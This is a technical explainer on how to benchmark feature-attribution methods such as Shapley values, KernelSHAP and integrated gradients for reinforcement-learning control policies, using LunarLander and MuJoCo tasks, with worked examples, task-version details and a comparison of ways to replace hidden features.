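# Evaluating feature-attribution methods on simulated control tasks such as MuJoCo and LunarLander

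## What does a benchmark for explanations of a control policy measure?

Feature-attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by giving each input a number, its attribution, that represents how much the input contributed to the output. Researchers developed most of these methods for models that make one-off predictions, such as the label of an image, and have since applied them to agents that control a simulated robot or vehicle. An explainer, meaning a method that produces attributions, might attribute a spacecraft's engine burn mostly to its falling speed and almost not at all to its tilt. Benchmarks check whether such attributions are correct, but "correct" can mean several things.

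### Agents, actions and returns

The agents in these tasks learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward. The observation is a list of numbers called features. The agent learns to maximize its return, which is the total reward over an episode. The policy, here usually a neural network, is the function that maps observations to actions.

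*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, one sequence of interactions or one action. The survey notes that the field has no agreed taxonomy, so a benchmark has to state which kind of explanation it evaluates. The attributions discussed here explain single actions, although researchers often average them over many states to describe a whole policy.

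LunarLander is a small simulated task in which the agent must land a spacecraft gently on a pad. MuJoCo's *Overview* describes MuJoCo as a general-purpose physics engine. It simulates a set of standard tasks in which jointed robots learn to swim, hop or run.

The running example is the lander. According to Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* page, its observation has eight features: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical speed, angle, angular velocity, and two on/off values for whether each leg touches the ground. The continuous version of the task has two action dimensions, each a number between −1 and 1. The first controls the main engine, which is off below 0 and runs at 50% to 100% of full power as the number rises from 0 to 1. The second controls the side boosters, which fire only below −0.5 or above 0.5. The agent earns reward for approaching the pad, slowing down and staying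 level. It loses 0.3 points for each frame in which the main engine fires and 0.03 for each frame in which a side engine fires. It gains 100 points for landing safely and loses 100 for crashing.

### Dividing one action among the features

Suppose the policy sets the main-engine command to 0.3. An explainer needs something to compare this number with, so it takes the command the policy would have given with the features hidden and divides the difference among the features. Most explainers produce attributions that add up exactly to this difference, a property called completeness or efficiency.

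A network with eight inputs will not run on seven, so "hiding" a feature means putting a replacement value in its place, and the attributions depend on which value the explainer uses. A coalition is a subset of features left at their true values while the others are replaced. Write $v(S)$ for the policy's output, in one action dimension, when only the features in coalition $S$ keep their true values. The Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 result in game theory on sharing a payoff among players, then gives feature $i$ the attribution

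$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features. The bracket is the change in the output when feature $i$ joins the coalition. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ if the features arrive in random order. The Shapley value is therefore a feature's average effect on arrival, taken over every possible order.

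A made-up policy with two features shows the arithmetic. Let the main-engine command be

$$m=-v_y(1-y)-0.5,$$

where $y$ is the height and $v_y$ the vertical speed, negative when the lander falls. The command grows with the speed of the fall, and grows faster near the ground. The lander is at height 0.2 and falls at speed −1.0. The replacement values are a height of 0.8 and a speed of −0.5.

| Features left visible | Height used | Vertical speed used | Main-engine command |
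|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Height | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Vertical speed | 0.8 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| Both | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.3 |

Adding height first raises the command from −0.4 to −0.1, a change of 0.3. Adding it second raises the command from −0.3 to 0.3, a change of 0.6. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. For vertical speed, the two changes are 0.1 and 0.4, which average to 0.25. The attributions sum to 0.70, the total change in the command from −0.4 to 0.3.

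The number of coalitions doubles with each added feature. The lander's eight features make 256 coalitions, and a MuJoCo robot's 27 features make about 134 million. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider exact computation generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so larger tasks need an approximation.

### KernelSHAP and integrated gradients

The approximation researchers use most often on control agents is KernelSHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced it for predictive models in general. KernelSHAP needs only the ability to run the policy, and it explains one state and one action dimension as follows.

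1. Sample a number of coalitions. Each is a string $z$ of ones and zeros, with a one for every feature that keeps its true value.
2. For each coalition, fill in the hidden features from the background set, a store of states usually logged while the agent was running.
3. Run the policy on each of these composite observations and average its output over the background states. The result is one number, $v(z)$, per coalition.
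4. Fit a linear model $g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_j\phi_j z_j$ to those numbers by weighted least squares. The coefficients $\phi_j$ are the attributions.

The weights make the method work. A coalition with $|z|$ visible features out of $n$ receives the weight

$$\pi(z)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}.$$

For the lander, a coalition with one visible feature or one hidden feature has weight 0.125, which is twenty times the weight of a coalition with four visible features (0.00625). The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, so the fit must reproduce both exactly. This means that $\phi_0$ equals the average action over the background set, and all the coefficients, including $\phi_0$, sum to the agent's actual action.

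The regression can be checked by hand on the two-feature policy, with the single replacement state as the whole background set. Only the coalitions with one visible feature need fitting, and they have equal weight. Height alone accounts for 0.3 and vertical speed alone for 0.1, but the coefficients have to sum to 0.7. Least squares splits the missing 0.3 evenly, which gives 0.45 and 0.25, the same as before. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression always gives the Shapley values if it uses every coalition. If it uses only a sample of coalitions, the result has an estimation error, which is the gap between the explainer's output and the exact value of the quantity it is meant to compute.

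In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues applied this procedure to the continuous lander and five MuJoCo tasks. Each action dimension has its own set of attributions, so one time step produces 16 numbers for the lander and 216 for the largest robot, which has 27 features and 8 action dimensions.

Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, works differently. It moves in a straight line from a replacement state $x'$ to the actual state $x$ and adds up the slope of the policy's output $F$ along the way:

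$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Integrated gradients requires access to the network's gradients, but 20 to 300 evaluations are enough even when there are thousands of inputs. It also satisfies completeness. On the two-feature policy, the slope with respect to height averages −0.75 along the line and the height changes by −0.6, so height receives 0.45. Vertical speed receives 0.25. These values match the Shapley values because the formula is simple, but the two methods can differ for other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with both replacement values at 0 and the actual inputs at 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the input that equals 1, because that input is the smaller one all along the line. The Shapley values are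 one half each, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs are present.

### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

KernelSHAP accepts any function that returns a number, which in reinforcement learning could be the action, the return, or an estimate of the return. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) criticised earlier applied work for running standard software on policies and value functions (estimates of the expected return from a given state) without a theory of what the resulting numbers meant. Their longer paper, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), supplies that theory and separates three targets of explanation. Behaviour is how the agent acts. An outcome is a measurable consequence of its actions, which they take to be the expected return. A prediction is an estimate of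 an outcome, made by either the agent or an outside observer.

For behaviour with continuous actions they define the continuous policy game. Many control policies draw each action from a bell curve of fixed width, so what the state determines is the mean action $\mu(s)$. The features are the players, and the payoff of a coalition $C$ is the mean action to expect when only the features in $C$ are known:

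$$\tilde\mu_s(C)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu(S)\mid S_C=s_C\bigr].$$

The average covers the states that the agent visits under its own policy and that match the visible features. Shapley values of this game divide the difference between $\mu(s)$ and the agent's average action among the features. Beechey and colleagues prove that this is the only division that satisfies their four fairness conditions. Two of these conditions are that the shares add up to the whole difference and that a feature with no effect in any coalition receives zero. They also prove that no function of the visible features alone approximates the full policy's mean action with a lower mean squared error than averaging over matching states does. KernelSHAP by default fills in hidden features without regard to the visible ones. The game can use that method too, but the payoffs, and therefore the attributions, will generally differ.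 The 2025 paper includes no continuous example because estimating the required averages over continuous states is itself a hard problem.

The outcome game has the same players, but its payoff is the expected return when the agent acts on partial information in state $s$ and on full information everywhere else. A road-sign example from the same paper shows how much attributions can differ between the two games. A vehicle turns the way the arrow on a sign points, and turns at random if it cannot see the arrow. At the first junction the arrow points right, but the left and right turns lead to the destination by equally short routes. The arrow raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1, so its attribution for behaviour is 0.5. The expected return is 8 with or without the arrow, so its attribution for outcome is 0. At the second junction a wrong turn ends the trip. The expected return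 is 9 with the arrow and 4 without it, so the arrow's attribution for outcome is 5.

Attributions of a value function's prediction can be zero for features that affect the agent's behaviour and nonzero for features that don't. In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws. Its value function is therefore zero everywhere, and so is every attribution, even for the two opposing marks that the agent must notice to block a losing line. The 2023 paper gives an example of the reverse, a small grid in which moving north is the best action in every square. Shapley values of the value function give the vertical coordinate an attribution of −0.5 in one square, although hiding the coordinate would change neither the agent's move nor its return.

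Almost all attributions computed on MuJoCo tasks and LunarLander explain the policy's behaviour. Engelhardt and colleagues mention the episode return as an alternative payoff but set it aside because of the computation required. They would have to simulate episodes for each coalition, whereas computing the action takes only a pass through the network for each background state.

### Accuracy, faithfulness and return

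A benchmark for explanations of behaviour can test whether an explainer's estimate is numerically accurate, whether it is faithful to the policy (reflects what the policy actually relies on), and whether it carries any information about the return.

Numerical accuracy is the easiest to test, at least on a small task. For a fixed policy, state and background set, the lander's 256 coalitions determine one exact set of Shapley values, and the estimation error is the distance between the explainer's estimates and those values. The background set is part of the definition of the exact values, so changing it changes them, and an estimate that was accurate before may no longer be.

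Computing an attribution accurately does not establish that it is faithful. For the function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, integrated gradients and the Shapley value both have zero estimation error, but integrated gradients gives all the credit to one input and the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. Attribution methods also disagree outside contrived cases. Sarpong and Commey report a study by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that there is no ground-truth attribution to measure against, only attributions relative to a stated set of assumptions.

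Tests of faithfulness therefore work indirectly. A common one replaces the features with the largest attributions and measures how much the output changes. Another, called infidelity, compares the change that the attributions predict under a perturbation with the change that occurs. Both feed the policy altered observations, which makes the results hard to interpret. Sundararajan and colleagues reported in 2017 that they could not think of an empirical test that would separate a fault in the explainer from a fault in the model or an artefact of the altered input. If a lander's command jumps when the test replaces its height, the network may rely on height, or such a combination of height and speed may never have appeared in training.

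Attributions can describe a command accurately without bearing on the return. If the two-feature lander is higher up, at height 0.6, but still falling at −1.0, and the replacement values are the same, the command is −0.1 with both features visible, −0.3 with either one alone and −0.4 with neither. The Shapley values are 0.15 for height and 0.15 for vertical speed. An explainer that reports these values has no estimation error, and they fairly describe how both features raised the command. But the main engine is off for every command below 0, so the lander coasts under all four coalitions. As long as the side-booster command stays the same, the next state, the reward and the eventual return are also the same, so each feature's contribution to the outcome at this step is exactly zero.

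The mismatch persists when the engine fires. In the earlier state, at height 0.2, the command is above 0 only when both features are visible. Any effect on the return therefore requires both features, and the outcome game would split it equally between them, whereas the attributions of the command were 0.45 and 0.25. Beechey and colleagues (2023) found a similar case in a gridworld. The horizontal coordinate contributed more than the vertical one to the probability of the best action, but the two contributed equally to performance because the horizontal coordinate also made the worst action more likely.

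How much this matters depends on the task. When Engelhardt and colleagues ran agents with one feature blinded, the drop in return followed the attributions closely on some tasks and hardly at all on one. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a study of robot policies that take in images and written instructions, compared rankings of the inputs by their effect on the immediate action with rankings obtained by re-running the task. The test removed the top-ranked inputs, ran the policy again from the same starting state and scored the loss of success. Rankings from re-running scored 0.810, rankings from the immediate action 0.670 and random rankings 0.278. An input's effect on the immediate action is therefore informative about its effect on success, but leaves something out. The gap between the first two scores may be inflated, because the winning method and the test both re-run the task.

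## Which tasks, agents and states should the benchmark contain?

An explainer's score depends on the task, the agent trained on it, and the states taken from the agent's episodes. The six tasks that Engelhardt and colleagues used in 2024 are a reasonable starting set. They have 8 to 27 features and include robots that cannot fall and robots that fall easily.

| Task | What the agent controls | Features | Action dimensions | Training algorithm | Mean return ± standard deviation |
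|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLanderContinuous | Spacecraft with a main engine and side boosters | 8 | 2 | TQC | 278.54 ± 29.29 |
| Swimmer | Chain of three links in a fluid | 8 | 2 | TD3 | 353.50 ± 2.41 |
| Hopper | One-legged robot | 11 | 3 | TQC | 3,659.89 ± 6.30 |
| Walker2d | Two-legged robot | 17 | 6 | TD3 | 4,470.01 ± 13.47 |
| HalfCheetah | Flat running robot with a front and a back leg | 17 | 6 | TQC | 12,098.48 ± 107.42 |
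| Ant | Four-legged robot | 27 | 8 | TD3 | 5,966.68 ± 809.69 |

Each row describes one agent and gives its average return over 100 episodes. Returns are not comparable between tasks because each task has its own reward. TD3 and TQC are training algorithms for continuous actions. Both train the policy network alongside other networks that estimate its return, and correct for those networks' tendency to overestimate it.

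The lander's eight features (position, speed, angle, angular velocity and leg contacts) have inconsistent units. According to Gymnasium, a reading of 1 means 5 units per second for horizontal speed but 7.5 for vertical speed. This affects any step that measures the distance between states or shifts every feature by the same amount, but not an explainer that swaps one logged value for another.

### Task properties that affect the results

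A robot's joint angles and speeds are closely related. The *Hopper* page from the Farama Foundation, which maintains the Gymnasium library that supplies these tasks, lists five positions and six velocities in the observation, including each joint's angle and its rate of change. Only some combinations of the two occur in a regular gait, so an explainer that replaces one and keeps the other can give the policy a movement that the robot never makes. Ant has a stricter constraint, because four of its features together encode the torso's orientation and their squares must add up to 1. Replacing one of the four usually produces numbers that do not describe any orientation.

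The benchmark should include tasks with related features, because they separate explainers that consider the visible features when choosing replacement values from explainers that ignore them. If all features varied independently, the two approaches would give the same attributions. Related features cannot always replace each other, however. When Engelhardt and colleagues hid the angle of Swimmer's front tip, the agent did very well in some episodes and came to a standstill in others. It could still observe how fast the tip was turning, but that speed is zero at both ends of a stroke, so it does not show which side the tip is on.

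Some tasks end early when the robot falls. A Hopper episode stops when the torso drops to a height of 0.7 or leans 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page gives a wider lean limit of 1 radian, about 57 degrees. HalfCheetah and Swimmer always run for the full 1,000 steps. Early termination limits which states are logged. Hopper's log contains almost no states where the torso leans more than 0.2 radians, so an explainer that draws replacement values from it tests only small changes in the torso angle. Early termination also makes the return very sensitive to small errors in the action, which complicates tests that hide a feature and re-run the agent.

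Gaits are periodic, so a log contains many near-copies of the same state. Engelhardt and colleagues plotted about two Swimmer strokes over 70 time steps. At that rate, a 1,000-step episode repeats the stroke nearly 30 times, so a thousand states drawn from such episodes contain far fewer distinct situations. The lander, by contrast, descends, brakes and touches down once per episode. Ten episodes gave Engelhardt and colleagues 10,000 states for each MuJoCo task but about 1,700 for the lander, and those 1,700 include at most ten landings.

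Actions can also saturate, meaning that they are at the edge of their permitted range, which is −1 to 1 in all six tasks. Many policies stay within this range by passing the network's last output through the tanh function, which flattens towards both limits. Raising that output from 0 to 1 changes the action by 0.76, but raising it from 3 to 4 changes it by only 0.004. In a saturated state, a small change to an important feature therefore barely changes the action, although a replacement value far from the true one may still reveal the feature's importance. Saturation is likely on the lander, where the optimal strategy in theory is to fire the engine at full throttle or not at all. A benchmark should report how often each action dimension is at its limit.

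### Discrete and continuous LunarLander

LunarLander's actions are discrete by default. The agent chooses one of four: do nothing, fire the left engine, fire the main engine or fire the right engine. Only the continuous version lets the agent fire two engines at once and vary their power, although some commands in that version fire no engine.

The two versions also give the explainer different outputs. The continuous policy produces two throttle commands, which an explainer can divide among the features directly. For a discrete policy, the researcher has to choose a suitable number to explain, such as the probability of the chosen action. The action's own number is unsuitable because it is only a label, and a value of 2.5 has no meaning between action 2 (the main engine) and action 3 (the right engine).

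Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, treated these labels as quantities. Their method imitates a trained agent with a simpler, more readable model, and one model they tested was a linear regression that predicted the action's number and rounded it. On the lander, its errors built up until the craft crashed, and its return was −258.1% of that of the PPO agent it imitated. Results from the discrete version are therefore weak evidence about explainers for continuous control, even though both versions have the same eight features.

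### Task versions

Engelhardt and colleagues used LunarLander-v2 and v4 of the MuJoCo tasks. The current versions are LunarLander-v3 and v5 of the MuJoCo tasks. According to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*, Gymnasium 1.0.0 introduced both in October 2024, and no release up to 1.3.0 in April 2026 replaced them. Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page recommends v5 and keeps v4 available for reproducing older results.

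The version histories on the Farama Foundation's task pages, including *Ant*, *Half Cheetah* and *Swimmer*, show that the default observation grew only in Ant.

| Task | Features in the 2024 experiments | Features now | Other changes that could affect a benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 | 8 | Fixes a reset bug; wider stated limits for position, speed and angle |
| Swimmer | 8 | 8 | None with default settings |
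| Hopper | 11 | 11 | No bonus for a step on which the robot has fallen |
| Walker2d | 17 | 17 | Same bonus change; friction of the right foot rises from 0.9 to 1.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 17 | None with default settings |
| Ant | 27 | 105 | Same bonus change; reward now includes a penalty for contact forces |

Ant's 78 additional features are contact forces and torques on its body parts. Documentation for Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, lists 111 features for Ant, 84 of them contact forces. Version 4 removed all 84 by default, and version 5 restored all but six, which had always been zero.

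With 105 features instead of 27 and 8 action dimensions, one time step produces 840 attributions instead of 216, and the number of coalitions rises from about 134 million to about $4\times10^{31}$. The version number alone does not identify the observation a study used, because EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)* page, which documents another implementation of the same tasks, lists Ant-v5 with 27 features. A benchmark should report the observation's length as well as the task's name. In Gymnasium, setting `include_cfrc_ext_in_observation=False` restores the 27 features, and `contact_cost_weight=0` removes the contact penalty.

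Results from the two Ant versions are hard to compare even with the same explainer. Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, so some attribution can shift to contact forces from leg angles or torso height. The average error can also fall without the attributions for the original features becoming more accurate. Many contact forces are zero while a body part is off the ground, and an explainer can easily give them zero attributions. If the 27 original features kept the same errors and the 78 new ones had none, the root-mean-square error over all features would drop by about half.

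Changes to the physics matter too. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* announcement describes Walker2d's unequal foot friction as a bug. An agent trained on v4 may have learned to use its two feet differently, and if so, different attributions for the left and right legs would be correct. For the lander, a benchmark that scales features by their stated limits will produce different values for the same state in v2 and v3. MuJoCo's behaviour also changes slightly between simulator releases, even within one task version, so the benchmark should record the release number as well.

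### Choosing the agents

The benchmark needs agents that perform their task well, because those are the ones people are likely to want explained. Gymnasium counts a LunarLander episode as solved at 200 points, and Engelhardt and colleagues' agent averaged 279. The current versions of Hopper and Ant have reward thresholds of 3,800 and 6,000, and the Farama Foundation's *medium v0*, a dataset of recorded Swimmer episodes, lists a threshold of 360. The corresponding agents from 2024 fell less than 4% short of these thresholds. Common algorithms do badly on Swimmer unless the researcher adjusts the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count.

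A failed agent can make a benchmark meaningless. Qian and colleagues trained agents on the video game MsPacman with three algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, reduced each screen to 16 features and computed attributions. The A2C agent took the same action throughout, so its attributions were negligible and every simple model matched its behaviour trivially. The same happened on a second game, RoadRunner. Qian and colleagues concluded that these results were uninformative.

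If the policy's output never changes in a control task, every coalition produces the same number and all Shapley values are zero. A faulty explainer that always returns zero would then get a perfect score. A simple precaution is to log the agent's actions first and check how much each action dimension varies separately, because an agent may hold one joint's torque nearly constant while it moves the others.

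The policy's weights and any running averages that the software uses to rescale observations must stay fixed during the test, so that every explainer is applied to the same function. During training, TQC policies draw their actions at random around a central value. Explaining the central value keeps that randomness out of the attributions.

With only one agent per task, a benchmark can't separate the effects of the task from those of the training algorithm. In the 2024 experiments, the Hopper agent was trained with TQC and the Walker2d agent with TD3, so a difference between their attributions could come from the robot, the algorithm or the particular training run. Training agents with both algorithms on every task would help separate the effects of the robot and the algorithm, and repeating the training runs would help account for variation between them.

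In Qian and colleagues' lander results, the type of imitation model that earned the higher return depended on the agent being imitated. For the PPO agent, logistic regression kept 99.1% of the original return and a decision tree kept 81.8%. For the A2C agent the order was reversed, with 44.9% for logistic regression and 55.0% for the tree. For the DQN agent, logistic regression reached 198.4% and the tree 45.6%. A ranking of explainers could depend on the agent in the same way, although this study compared imitation models, not explainers.

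### Choosing the states

Engelhardt and colleagues computed attributions for 1,000 states drawn at random from logged episodes. The background set came from different episodes, so an explainer could not replace a feature with a value from the state it was explaining. Random sampling represents each situation in proportion to the time the agent spends in it, so averages over the sample can hide a feature that matters only briefly.

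The alternative is to divide the movement into phases and sample each one. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, did the first part of this for HalfCheetah-v5. They froze a TD3 policy, logged five episodes of 1,000 steps and placed the states on a two-dimensional map with similar states close together. They then grouped the states into $K$ clusters, tried every $K$ from 2 to 20, and kept the one that made the next cluster easiest to predict. Their measure was

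$$H_c(K)=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_{ij}\log p_{ij},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of states in cluster $i$ and $p_{ij}$ is the share of those states that lead to cluster $j$ at the next step. A value of zero would mean that each cluster always leads to the same next one.

The best number of clusters was ten. The clusters correspond to recognisable phases of running, such as landing on the front leg or leaning back before a jump. About 95% of states led to a different phase at the next step, so a phase typically lasts a single time step, or 0.05 seconds. The robot either completes a cycle of six phases or passes through four more before starting again.

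Each phase contains between 251 and 764 of the 5,000 states. A random draw of 1,000 would include about 50 states from the smallest phase and 153 from the largest, whereas a balanced draw would include 100 from each phase. For a steady runner like this one, random sampling already covers every phase reasonably well.

Reporting results by phase may matter more than balancing the sample. In phase 5 the robot has just left the ground, and it goes on to either phase 0 or phase 6. Yasui and colleagues fitted a simple additive model to the policy's actions before each of these transitions. The body's pitching speed contributed much more before phase 6 than before phase 0. They overstate the case when they argue that an average over whole episodes would probably miss this difference because pitching speed matters only in phase 5. Their results also show a strong contribution in phases 2 and 4, and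 they did not compute the average for comparison.

Averaging over all states can still hide a feature that matters in only a few of them. Only 244 of the 5,000 states lead from phase 5 to phase 6. If a feature had an average absolute attribution of 1.0 in those states and 0.1 everywhere else, its overall average would be just 0.14. Sampling the phases equally would not help, because phase 5 makes up 11% of the log and would make up 10% of a balanced sample. Reporting results separately for each phase, and for each branch where the movement divides, would show where the feature matters more. The researcher can recover the episode-wide average by weighting each phase's average by its share of the log.

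Phases found by clustering are specific to one agent. Yasui and colleagues' agent had an average return of 9,668, about 20% below that of the 2024 HalfCheetah agent, which is faster and may well run with a different gait. To compare explainers across several agents, a benchmark must define phases in the same way for all of them, for example by which feet are touching the ground.

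## What should replace an observation that the explainer hides?

The replacement values determine which action the explainer compares with the agent's own, and therefore which attributions are correct. Researchers use five kinds.

| What replaces the hidden features | Question the attributions answer |
|---|---|
| Zeros | Why does the action differ from the action in the all-zero state? |
| Each feature's mean | Why does it differ from the action at the average observation? |
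| One chosen state | Why does it differ from the action in that state? |
| Many background states, drawn without regard to the visible features | Which inputs to the network move the action away from the agent's average action? |
| States drawn to be plausible given the visible features | Which observations carry the information that moves the action away from that average? |

### Zeros and means

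Zero is the default baseline in many implementations of integrated gradients, according to Sarpong and Commey. Qian and colleagues value LunarLander because its features have an explicit physical meaning, but this also makes zero a poor stand-in for "unknown". A horizontal position of zero means the craft is centred over the pad, an angle of zero means it is upright, and a leg contact of zero means the leg is off the ground. Eight zeros describe an upright, motionless lander at the pad with both legs off the ground, a state an agent would see for a moment at most.

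Replacing features with zero can also hide their influence on the policy. With a single replacement state, both the Shapley value and integrated gradients give a feature no credit when its true value equals its replacement value. The leg contacts, which are zero during the descent, would therefore receive no credit until landing. The horizontal position of a perfectly centred lander would also receive no credit, even if the policy keeps the side boosters off because the lander is centred.

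An out-of-range value such as −999 does not solve the problem. Beechey and colleagues rejected using a special placeholder because an agent trained without it has not learned to treat it as a missing value.

Replacing an observation with its mean keeps the input closer to what the agent usually observes, and can completely change the attributions. For a linear policy, each attribution is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its true value and its replacement value. For example, the policy $a=2x_1+x_2$ outputs the action 3 in the state (1, 1), and its attributions are $2(1-r_1)$ and $1-r_2$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the replacement values.

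| Replacement values | Action with both hidden | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros: (0, 0) | 0 | 2 × (1 − 0) = 2 | 1 × (1 − 0) = 1 |
| Means: (0.9, 0) | 1.8 | 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2 | 1 × (1 − 0) = 1 |

The ranking reverses although the policy and the state are the same and neither row has estimation error. The first feature has twice the weight, but its value of 1 is barely above its usual 0.9, so it explains little of what is unusual about this action. Sarpong and Commey treat dependence on the replacement values as a fault only if the researcher does not state those values or presents the result as the one true attribution.

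The mean may be an impossible or rare state. A leg that touches the ground in a tenth of the logged states has a mean contact value of 0.1, which the sensor never reports. A joint that swings back and forth may have a mean position in the middle of its range, where it spends the least time.

### One chosen state

A researcher can avoid impossible averages by choosing a real state for comparison, such as a lander hovering above the pad or a robot standing still. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, proposed rules for this choice. Their guidelines are for classifiers, and they define the best replacement state by three properties:

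1. It lies on the decision boundary, where the model has no preference between the two classes.
2. It lies within the range of the data on which the model was trained.
3. It is the closest such point to the input being explained.

To find points on the boundary, the algorithm starts at an input and steps towards a randomly chosen example of the other class. It takes larger steps the further the predicted probability is from 0.5, and stops when the probability reaches 0.5. The third property is included because integrated gradients adds up slopes along a straight line. A line from a distant boundary point may cross the boundary again on the way to the input, which would mix the slopes from that crossing into the result.

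Morasso and colleagues tested the idea with integrated gradients on four synthetic two-class datasets, ranging from one with two features to simulated brain images with 5,290 features. In their examples, the closest boundary point produced only positive attributions, whereas distant or random points produced both positive and negative ones. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, although they count it as a success. They chose the closest point partly because they expected it to make the attributions positive, and a feature can count against a decision.

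A continuous action has no decision boundary, although some actions have a natural threshold, such as the command of 0 above which the lander's main engine fires. The earlier two-feature policy $m=-v_y(1-y)-0.5$ gives a command of 0.3 at height 0.2 and vertical speed −1.0. The closest state with a command of exactly 0 has a height of about 0.41 and a vertical speed of about −0.85. With that state as the replacement, height receives 0.20 and vertical speed 0.10, compared with 0.45 and 0.25 for the earlier replacement state. The attributions now explain why the engine is firing at all, which is arguably more useful to know.

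The adaptation has limits. "Closest" depends on the units of height and speed, which are inconsistent on the lander. The side boosters have no single neutral point because they have two thresholds with a dead zone between them. Zero torque is an obvious candidate for the neutral point of a robot's joints, but a running robot may pass through it in many unrelated postures.

### Many background states

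KernelSHAP usually avoids singling out one state and averages the policy's output $f$ over the background set $B$:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim B}\bigl[f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where $x_S$ are the visible features and $x'_{\bar S}$ the hidden ones, taken from a background state $x'$. This is marginal replacement, the rule that Engelhardt and colleagues used.

Mean replacement and marginal replacement can give different attributions when the policy is nonlinear, because the action at the average state may differ from the average action over many states. Suppose a policy sets a command equal to the size of the lander's tilt, $a=|\theta|$, and the lander spends half its time at a tilt of 0.5 and half at −0.5. At a tilt of 0.5, the command is 0.5. The mean tilt is 0, which gives a command of 0, so mean replacement attributes 0.5 to the tilt. The average command over the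 background states is 0.5, so marginal replacement attributes nothing to it. Mean replacement compares the lander with an upright one, while marginal replacement compares it with how this agent usually flies. For a linear policy the two methods agree, so any background set with means of 0.9 and 0 would reproduce the attributions of 0.2 and 1 in the table above.

The agent's own behaviour produces the log, so a retrained agent that visits different states has a different average action. Its attributions can therefore change even in a state where it acts exactly as before. Using one background set for several agents removes this difference, but the set may include states that some of them never visit.

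It also matters whether the replacement values for the hidden features all come from the same background state. If they do, they are at least consistent with each other. If the explainer draws each one separately, it can combine the left leg contact of a landed craft with the height of one that has just started its descent. Beechey and colleagues use "joint marginal" for values taken together from one state, but *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), a study of Shapley explanations in high-stakes settings, uses "joint-marginal" for values drawn separately. The analysts in that study rated the separate version the clearest of the variants, even though it produces the most impossible inputs, so clarity to readers is a poor guide to which replacement a benchmark should use.

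### Marginal and conditional replacement

Replacement values for the hidden features may be consistent with each other but not with the visible features. Conditional replacement, the rule in the continuous policy game of Beechey and colleagues, addresses this by averaging only over states that match the visible features. The two rules can differ widely when features are related. For example, suppose a policy chooses the action $a=2x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, which always equals $x_1$. Both features average zero, and the state is (1, 1).

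| Features left visible | Marginal: average action | Conditional: average action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 2 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| **Attributions of ($x_1$, $x_2$)** | **(2, 0)** | **(1, 1)** |

The methods differ only in the third row. With $x_2$ visible, marginal replacement fills in $x_1$ with values from anywhere in the log, and the average action is 0. Conditional replacement fills in $x_1 = 1$, the only value consistent with the visible $x_2$, so the average action is 2. Under conditional replacement, either feature alone reveals the whole action, so the two share the credit equally.

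The main argument for marginal replacement is that it describes the function the network computes. The network never uses $x_2$, so $x_2$ should get no attribution. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended it for almost all uses, arguing that conditional replacement confuses association with causation. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that marginal replacement measures a well-defined causal effect, namely how the model's output changes when someone sets an input. It is therefore the natural choice for finding out which sensor readings a controller uses.

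Replacing one input while leaving the others unchanged can create physically impossible states, such as a lander high above the pad with both legs on the ground. The policy still produces an output for such a state, but it was never trained on one, so the output need not be sensible. Aas, Jullum and Løland made this argument for conditional replacement, and warned that closely related features could get implausibly large attributions.

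In the two-feature example, the policies $2x_1$, $x_1+x_2$, $2x_2$ and $12x_1-10x_2$ produce the same action whenever $x_1=x_2$, so four agents that used them would behave identically. Marginal replacement gives these policies attributions of (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (12, −10) respectively, while conditional replacement gives (1, 1) for all four. Nothing in the agent's experience favours one of these policies over another, so which one it learns may depend on the network's random starting weights. Marginal attributions can therefore differ between training runs that lead to the same behaviour.

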